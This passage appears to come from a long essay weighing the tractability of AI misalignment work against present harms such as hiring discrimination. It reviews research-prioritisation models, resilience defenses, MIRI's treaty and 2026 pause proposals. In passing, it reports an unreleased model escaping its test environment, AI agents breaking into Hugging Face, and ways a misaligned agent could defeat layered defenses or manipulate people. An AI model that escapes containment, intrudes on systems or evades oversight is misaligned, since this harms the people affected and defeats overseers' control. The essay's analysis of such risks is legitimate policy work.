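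The chance that the next doubling succeeds rises slightly, from 2.5 to 3.3 percent, because fewer doublings remain before the upper limit. With a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, each failed doubling would make the next one seem less likely to succeed. What past failures imply about the next doubling therefore depends partly on a limit that nobody can observe.

The chance that further work will succeed also depends on what else people have learned. Kwa's readers discussed a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. One thought the next 100 hours would probably have more than a 1 percent chance of success, since the student might find a trick. Another thought less than 1 percent was reasonable if the student had tried every available tool and could learn nothing new. Alignment researchers are more like a student who can still take classes, because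 they keep getting new methods and new models to test them on.

An approach that has not yet worked may be flawed, or it may be sound but need more time because the problem is hard. Wu (2026) models this further ambiguity in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. A solver can keep working on existing approaches or spend resources to think of a new one. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a sound one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

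A solver who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, the solver should sometimes return to an approach it dropped. Failure with a second approach suggests that the problem is hard, which makes it a little more likely that the first approach was sound. This effect can be small. In one of Wu's examples, the chance that the first approach is sound rises only from 20.1 to 20.8 percent, and the solver still becomes more pessimistic about how soon it will work. Even so, people may be wrong to write off an alignment method permanently after one disappointing attempt.

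Wu also derives when to stop looking for new approaches. If the problem is solvable even in the hard case, the solver should never stop, even if a problem known to be hard would not have been worth starting. After a very long run of failures, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed. Flawed approaches fail on easy and hard problems alike, so the solver learns little about the difficulty from these failures, and trying a new approach looks worthwhile again. If the hard case is impossible, the solver should stop after a limited number of approaches, because one of them would probably have worked by then if the problem were easy.

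Wu's model, like Cotton-Barratt's formula, depends mostly on whether the problem might have no solution. But Wu's solver has only one problem to work on, and effort on an existing approach carries no penalty. The model can explain why a person devoted to alignment should persist after many failures, but it can't show that a funder should choose alignment over civil-rights enforcement.

### Deadlines

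Fusion power would still be valuable if it came twenty years late. A method for controlling a dangerous AI system may be useless if it arrives after somebody has built the system. What counts is then the total effort by the deadline, r, and not just the effort so far. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra unit today makes the difference only if D lies between r and r + 1, which has a chance of:

1 / (r ln(y/z))

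If total effort will grow tenfold before the deadline, an extra dollar today has a tenth of the effect estimated from past spending. Advocates who multiply the importance of misalignment by how neglected it is now, while expecting large budgets later, overstate the value of extra funding today.

The same reasoning favors preparing for AI that arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the problem would receive ten times as much work in total if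 AI came late. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

Cotton-Barratt then assumed the opposite extreme, in which work today attracts more work later. An extra 1 percent of effort now would leave the total 1 percent higher at any later date, so the comparison depends on how much work each case has already had. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable.

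These figures are uncertain. Each median came from five to eight people, and their estimates of how much more total work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the result. The estimates are also more than a decade old. Someone who now considers arrival by 2035 as likely as arrival in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1, raising the first result from 3.3 to 15 if nothing else changed.

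### Misdirected early work

Research done too early may address the wrong problem. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness, because the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help. But he also gives reasons to start early. A small field can change direction more easily than a large one, researchers who improve their skills or recruit others early benefit for longer, and some results must build on earlier ones, however many people are available. In 2014 he recommended more of this preparatory work over the following decade, with direct research on the risks becoming more important later.

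Nearsightedness was a strong objection to alignment research in the early 2010s. Much of that research concerned idealized agents rather than language models, and it probably contributed little to the training methods that now reduce covert actions. The objection is weaker today for research on systems similar to current ones, because researchers can test their ideas directly. It still applies to research on a superintelligence that might work quite differently.

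Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to determine when AI will begin to transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work suited to that uncertainty. Some of that work will be wasted because it prepares for dates or designs that never come about. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this discourages people too much. Someone might reasonably spend years preparing for an early arrival that has a 1 percent chance, but in most of the other 99 percent of cases the effort will look foolish afterward.

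### Work that may do harm

Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves out work that makes a problem worse, because a chance of success can't be negative. Suppose a project has probability q of helping and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is 2q − 1 times that of a project certain to help. If q is 60 percent, the project has one-fifth of that value. At 50 percent its expected value is zero, and below that it does more harm than good on average. Doubt about whether a project will help or harm can therefore matter far more than doubt about whether a problem will take ten or a million times the work done so far.

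A commenter on Kwa's essay cites Luke Muehlhauser, who has made grants for AI governance, as saying that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. This makes a small positive estimate of an intervention's value hard to trust, though the expected value need not be zero, since the possible good may be larger than the possible harm.

Technical research faces the same doubt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to make models do what people want. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which drew more money into building capable models. Researchers still disagree about whether it reduced the risk overall.

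Known remedies can also do harm, as Scared Straight did. But evaluators could discover that mistake by comparing young people who took part in the program with others who did not. Researchers can't make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has not happened, so harmful alignment work might go unnoticed for much longer. A funder can reduce this danger by asking how a project might backfire. Work that makes an AI agent more obedient also makes it more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. A better test for deception has fewer obvious ways to do harm, provided that developers don't treat a passing score as proof of safety.

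## Reducing misalignment risk without solving alignment

People can make a danger smaller without removing its cause. Engineers cannot prevent earthquakes, but strict building codes save lives when one strikes. Similarly, even if developers never find a reliable way to make an advanced AI system follow human intent, other people could still limit the damage it can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, or delay building it until it is safer, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants.

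If either proposal would work, the premise that no one knows how to reduce the risk of misalignment is false. A critic could narrow the premise to the claim that no one knows how to align an advanced system, but that claim doesn't imply that effort spent on misalignment achieves nothing.

### Defenses outside the model

A misaligned system has to act through something to do serious harm, such as a payment network, a power grid or a laboratory that makes DNA to order. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses there rather than in the model.

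Narayanan and Kapoor developed this argument to address misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the sender knows the email's purpose. Training the model to refuse is therefore a weak protection. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defenses to protect against misaligned AI, since a well-secured server is hard to break into, whether the attacker is a criminal or a program pursuing the wrong goal.

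Limits on access should help too. Under the security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires, so an AI agent that schedules deliveries would be unable to pay suppliers. Institutions add further checks, such as banks' financial controls and safety regulators' power to stop a dangerous process. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast and can therefore stop a runaway program even if nobody understands the cause.

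Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Their measures include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of failures, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and they expect all of these to be useful however AI develops. So by their own account, people already know several ways to reduce misalignment risk.

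In a 2026 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the same two authors describe how well resilience has worked in the past. When the internet let malicious software spread by itself, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and the attacks cost billions of dollars. Companies and governments responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, fixing flaws faster and paying people who reported them, rather than by restricting access to computers. To protect against biological attacks, the authors recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information.

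The post is about misuse, so it supports resilience against misalignment only if the same defenses work against both. Many do, but a criminal usually attacks from outside, while a misaligned agent may already be inside, with passwords the company gave it. A firewall does nothing to stop such an agent. Least privilege and human approval of important decisions matter more against it than most of the defenses that worked against computer worms.

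### Far more capable systems

Layered defenses give less protection when they tend to fail together. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three defenses, each of which stops 90 percent of attempts. If the defenses fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if every attempt that gets past one defense also gets past the other two, one in ten succeeds. Even at one in a thousand, a system that made a thousand independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A more capable system might make more attempts and find weaknesses that the defenses share.

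The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this worry, since both companies presumably have better security than a typical hospital. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) predicted in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Amodei also notes that the break-in hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can absorb such shocks.

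Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI also helps defenders, who can use it to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. They think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent, so they do not expect defenders to face an opponent vastly more capable than their own tools.

Much therefore depends on whether defenders will have trustworthy AI systems about as capable as the dangerous one. If a developer's strongest models all share the same flaw, using one to guard another adds little protection, and people would have to rely on weaker models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

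Some resilience measures could make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition and the open release of models, partly so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but they acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

### Why resilience is hard to enact

In their 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak policymaking for the lack of progress on resilience. The American government would have to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies and help schools, hospitals and small utilities that can't defend themselves. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made it bad at this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection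 for safety researchers.

By contrast, they call restrictions on AI companies "tractable" because a president can impose them alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry. They oppose such restrictions, partly because they expect them to fail. This everyday meaning of "tractable" can be far from the one a ranking needs. A president might restrict AI companies within a week but reduce the risk very little, while a program to secure hospitals might reduce it more but never get through Congress.

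Extra money could still buy some resilience without action by Congress. A foundation can pay experts to find flaws in a hospital's software, and a DNA company can screen its orders voluntarily. Many hospitals have had no such help, so the second grant should do nearly as much good as the first. Parts of resilience therefore look tractable in the strict sense, at least for ordinary cyberattacks. Nobody knows how much this work would reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment, because that depends on how the defenses would perform against AI systems that don't exist yet.

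### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should stop building superintelligence because alignment is unsolved, and MIRI, their institute, has drafted a treaty to stop it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI has long said on its website that survival depends on delaying superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary".

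MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the treaty in full. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

- above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to report the training run and let inspectors monitor it
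- above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model would be illegal
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training would be illegal

The treaty's limits would have banned all of the roughly 30 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. MIRI would still let people use current, safe AI applications.

To enforce the limits, governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored buildings. A cluster would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 such chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster of that size would therefore be of little use for evading the limits, unless better methods cut the computation needed. If training became ten times more efficient, the same chips could do the equivalent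 training in six months. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research on more efficient training, and to let a technical body lower the thresholds as methods improve.

The treaty would allow short-notice inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted military action against a site developing superintelligence. MIRI took many of these provisions from arms control agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and START I. In that sense, slowing development is a known remedy, since governments have already used inspections and equipment limits to control nuclear weapons.

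### Whether limits can last

Kapoor and Narayanan think the nuclear comparison fails. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but they see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, rival states can match the leading models within months, and anyone can download and run open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best. They also point out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and sometimes military confrontation.

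They conclude that limits on who can build AI would gain a few months at most unless governments kept tightening them. A government might start by licensing the largest models, then ban open-weight models, then restrict where researchers may travel. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat all these restrictions, and the damage would be greater if the country had neglected its other defenses.

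MIRI answers that AI does have a physical bottleneck. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could watch a few factories much more easily than they could track software. This reply is strong for the largest training runs, but weaker if efficient methods let people train dangerous models on chips already scattered around the world. In a talk summarized in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult.

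The treaty also supports part of the objection. MIRI tried to write rules that would work, and the result includes limits on research, inspection of clusters the size of a university laboratory's, and a right to use force. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that serious enforcement would become this demanding.

Their case is weaker against a delay meant to reduce misalignment. A rule against misuse has to keep a capability from every criminal, and fails once one open-weight model catches up, whereas a slowdown aimed at misalignment has to hold back the few developers at the frontier. If other developers advance mainly by copying these leaders, they will slow down too. If they can advance alone, the slowdown gains only the time they need to catch up.

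People disagree about which of these is closer to the truth for China. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes that the American lead is large, especially in advancing the frontier rather than following it. Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of a few months measures how soon others match a capability that already exists, so both claims could be true.

Even a few months to prepare for new capabilities can be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time. They consider such testing a mild measure and object most strongly to limits meant to keep AI scarce.

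### What happened in 2026

In February, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change illustrates the basic weakness of a pledge by one company, which alone is disadvantaged by stopping while its rivals continue.

In August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused training at the frontier and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). By September 11, Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) wrote that an agreement might be difficult.

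Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that the essay links to. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

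The two governments that matter most were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But later that month the White House announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and legally non-binding agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors.

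Also in September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after further security failures. Infobae reports that Altman and Brockman later said this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that such decisions were hard to make without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* says it was still unclear at the end of November whether the pause had ended.

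Amodei called for legislation on November 30, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he instead wants regulators to be able to block a model's training, release or internal use if its risks are unacceptable. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. Developers could not proceed with a model that crossed certain capability thresholds unless its safety improved to match, but Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be.

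Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a milder version. It will wait 14 days, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

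Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have had similar access to Anthropic's new models as employees. Mowshowitz calls this kind of commitment excellent but says that companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports and audits will achieve much unless someone can act on a bad result, and New York's hiring audits have the same weakness.

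### Measuring the speed limit

Any rule that takes effect at a level of capability needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower number.

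Developers calculate perplexity after the first stage of training, so it misses improvements from later training and from letting a model reason before it answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in those years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between companies. Webtekno adds that they come from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't check them, and that Altman and Brockman proposed no way of enforcing their limits.

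Money and research could help with these problems. Better measures, and better ways to verify what a chip is doing, would make a slowdown easier to enforce if governments ever agreed to one. Developing these methods is a fairly ordinary technical project that doesn't require solving alignment.

### What a delay would achieve

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down a little. For the sake of argument, he assumes that AI systems building their own successors would need six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

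The legally required waiting period Amodei wants would do more. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, within the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The real delay would be shorter, though, because a company could keep using the previous model to improve the next one while it waited. It might also spend the wait on tests it would have run anyway.

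Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment, but that today's models give them plenty to study. If he is right, slowing development makes alignment research more valuable by giving it more time to succeed. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if solving the problem could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion, a delay that let researchers do twice as much work before a dangerous system arrived would raise the chance of success by about 5 percentage points.

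A fixed delay achieves much less if alignment has no solution, because the dangerous system still arrives later. Hospitals and power companies would have more time to prepare, but they might not be able to prepare well enough. MIRI's proposal to halt development for as long as necessary would keep reducing the risk even if alignment has no solution, provided the halt held. Such a halt is much harder to achieve than a fixed delay, because the United States and China would have to reach an agreement and maintain it.

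In reply to doubts about political will, MIRI argues that many policies lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. Some events of 2026 fit this account. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge in February, and by November it was delaying a model and asking for laws that could stop it from training one. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, in Common Dreams, reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligence. Punto Informatico suggests that the new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances of a law on AI development, but Trump could veto it. An extra dollar for the campaign might achieve nothing for years and then matter a great deal, so any estimate of its average effect would be little more than a guess.

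## Whether tractability alone can justify the ranking

Even if misalignment is much less tractable than discrimination, job loss or market concentration, as the critics claim, it could still deserve more effort if it is more important or more neglected. In the earlier worked example, the uncertain catastrophe ranked higher despite being 40 times less tractable. Critics who rank present harms higher therefore have to explain why tractability should outweigh importance and neglectedness, or offer a different argument about duties, governments or timing.

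### If nothing can be done

Tractability alone can decide a ranking when one of the problems has zero tractability. Effort that can't reduce a catastrophe at all is worth nothing, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Moral philosophers have a similar principle, "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. After a train crash, medics pass over a passenger they can't save, even one with the worst injuries, and treat someone they can help.

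To justify the ranking by tractability alone, a critic has to show that no one can reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment by any means. Even a proof that alignment is impossible wouldn't be enough, because people could still limit the damage or refuse to build the system, and the proof would give them a strong reason to support a ban.

Skeptics about AI catastrophe often say that people could easily refuse to build a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" is "straightforward: don't build one". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss his remark together with the "checkpoints" that Richards and colleagues describe. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on checkpoints once a superintelligence exists, because it might earn money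 on financial markets or manipulate people into giving it what it needs. They find decisions made before anyone builds it more promising. But anyone who believes that people can stop a catastrophe at some stage can't also say that nothing can be done about it.

A critic might instead claim that nobody can do anything useful yet, a stronger version of Ord's point about nearsightedness. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) found that few people seem to hold this view firmly, and they expected research and policy work to stay relevant for longer than the view assumes.

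Doubt about whether anything will work lowers the value of trying, but not to zero. A lifeguard who isn't sure that a swimmer is still alive has good reason to go in. Similarly, if there is an even chance that nothing can reduce the risk, the expected value of an attempt is half what it would be if we knew that something could.

### When the stakes are similar

When two problems are equally important and equally neglected, tractability alone can justify ranking one above the other. A regulator facing two equally harmful hiring tools should start with the one that is easier to fix. This is hard to object to, but it supports putting present harms first only if their stakes are similar to those of catastrophic misalignment, and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

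*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events such as elections) tried to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

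In the worked example, the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000. With the experts' figure, an extra unit of effort on it is worth 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the present harm. With the superforecasters' figure, it is worth 0.019, almost the same as for the present harm. The loss of 1,000 is invented, but the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians is real, and it is entirely a disagreement about how probable the catastrophe is.

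People also disagree about how to weigh harms they agree on. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observe that work on alignment mostly reflects a wish to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while work on present harms prioritizes people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone with the second outlook might accept the 3 percent estimate and still consider the stakes similar. Their ranking would then depend far more on whose interests they put first than on tractability.

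A critic could also argue that systemic harms might add up to a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their shift of focus to this distinction, though they think systemic risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is serious, the stakes of present harms and misalignment are closer than they first appear. But the remedies would then have to keep whole institutions from decaying, and a lawsuit over biased hiring software does little to prevent that.

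### What a government can justify

A government needs better reasons than a private donor because it can force people to obey. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to make policy, because no one can explain where the numbers come from. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work, and they accept that the forecasts may help companies.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. No comparable records exist for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

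A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to calculate how often a catastrophic one should occur. But AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

Forecasters then have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at most at a hundredth of that figure. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others.

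A forecaster's past success doesn't show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the floor affects only one forecast in a hundred, and only slightly. Under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, the number of forecasts needed to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse is on the order of:

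1 / ε⁴

With a floor of 1 percent, that is 100 million forecasts. But if the true chance of extinction were one in a million, the second forecaster would overstate it by a factor of 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor combine this with a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the open release of AI models, it harms companies that depend on them. It owes those companies an explanation, and a forecaster's guess is a poor one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

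Tractability supports a strong case for putting present harms first. A rejected applicant can show a court how an employer treated her, but nobody can show that a licensing rule prevented extinction. Even an employer who dislikes inspections usually accepts that racial discrimination is wrong. A government should therefore use its powers first where citizens can check the results and the people it burdens can accept the reasons.

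This case relies only partly on tractability. Doubts about the probability of extinction concern the problem's importance, and a government's duty to justify coercion can rule out methods that work. A permanent curfew, for example, might greatly reduce street crime and still be impossible to justify. Checking results does bear on tractability, because an agency that can't tell whether a rule works can't improve it or know whether more money would help.

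The case also supports ranking measures rather than problems. A grant for alignment research restricts nobody's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor call research funding an area where compromise is healthy. However, the extra research they want would mostly address the risks of AI as a normal technology. Some remedies for discrimination do badly by this standard. Nobody has measured how much discrimination New York's audits prevent, and disparate impact is so controversial that a president ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing it. A rule requiring AI companies to secure their test environments might do better, since legislators could justify it by citing the break-in at Hugging Face, without estimating the chance of extinction.

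The philosopher Huw Price would place the burden of proof on the other side. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals already work this way, accepting many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Price also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite either. Price thinks decision-makers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

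Price's principle supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't by itself justify every restriction. Delaying the shuttle would have embarrassed NASA and put it somewhat behind schedule, while halting AI development would affect people all over the world. Price acknowledges that the engineers had designed the system they were warning about, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems that don't exist yet. Funding research or testing a model can therefore require much less justification than banning one.

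A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on probabilities made a different objection, that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the essay's own case. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can forecast the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

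Another reader noted that a government could have a reliable probability of catastrophe and still not know what a particular policy would change. Forecasters can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable so that they can sell them. This is an objection from tractability, since it concerns the effect of extra effort. It also applies to audits of hiring tools, because some employers would have fixed their tools anyway. In that case, though, researchers could compare employers that face audits with those that don't.

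### Present harms first, later risks afterward

Work on present harms might also prepare people for later ones. Inspectors who examine hiring software gain experience with AI companies, and courts that hear cases about the software work out who is responsible for what an automated system does. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that near- and long-term issues are connected in many ways, and that current decisions about a technology may heavily constrain later decisions.

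Stix and Maas add that problems such as surveillance and automation are likely to grow as AI becomes more capable, and can leave a society more vulnerable to dangers from advanced systems. Existing rules can be a second-best way to handle a new problem, but using them is often better than waiting for new legislation. Incidents also create opportunities to pass laws. Stix and Maas credit public anger over algorithmic discrimination and surveillance with several changes, including the British government's decision to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

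But they use these points to argue for cooperation now, and say nothing about finishing one job before starting the other. Their model is an "incompletely theorized agreement", a constitutional law term for when people agree on what to do but disagree about why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also warn that the opportunity to shape AI policy may pass as public attitudes and business interests become fixed.

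Their historical evidence is suggestive but limited. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety standards for combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms control treaty by staying united on concrete policy goals. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. Three selected cases can't show how much unity mattered, and none of them involved people building institutions for a small problem and then using them on a catastrophic one.

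Such institutions would probably help only partly with misalignment. A legal right to inspect a company's software would be useful for both problems, but an inspector who can calculate an impact ratio still can't tell whether a model is hiding its aims. New York's enforcement of its audit law also offers little to build on. Timing may be a bigger problem. The Google search case has already lasted six years, and some people at AI companies expect dangerous systems sooner than that.

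A related argument is that ordinary measures against human recklessness and malice would also prevent an AI catastrophe, so preventing one requires few dedicated resources. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a good independent reason to reduce recklessness doesn't make work on takeover scenarios unnecessary. People may have to study those scenarios to find out which kinds of recklessness matter most.

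Anyone who recommends work on present harms as preparation for misalignment also has to give up the premise that no one can reduce its risk, because the preparation is supposed to reduce it. Conversely, methods developed for misaligned models may help against discrimination, since social bias was one of the ten alignment failures in the automated experiment.

### Different resources, different rankings

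The ranking assumes that effort spent on one problem is lost to the other, which is truer of some resources than others. Civil-rights lawyers can't easily retrain as alignment researchers, and labor inspectors have no legal authority over how a company tests its models. Machine learning researchers can switch more easily because measuring bias and measuring deception take similar skills. A foundation can fund either problem unless its donors have restricted how it spends their money.

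Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer's year of work does 5 units of good on discrimination or 1 on misalignment, and a machine learning researcher's year does 2 on discrimination or 4 on misalignment. Together they achieve 7 if both work on discrimination, 5 if both work on misalignment, and 9 if the lawyer works on discrimination and the researcher on misalignment. Discrimination is the better choice if everyone has to work on the same problem, but the researcher would still be wrong to switch to it.

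Legislative time is the clearest case of a shared resource, since a committee that spends a month on a bill about extinction can't spend that month on one about hiring software. But the best choice also depends on an institution's powers and on what others are doing. A legislature in a country with no major AI developer may be able to do much about discrimination and very little about how companies train advanced models. A donor may do more good by funding work that governments neglect. An equality agency has to enforce existing law, however likely its director thinks extinction is.

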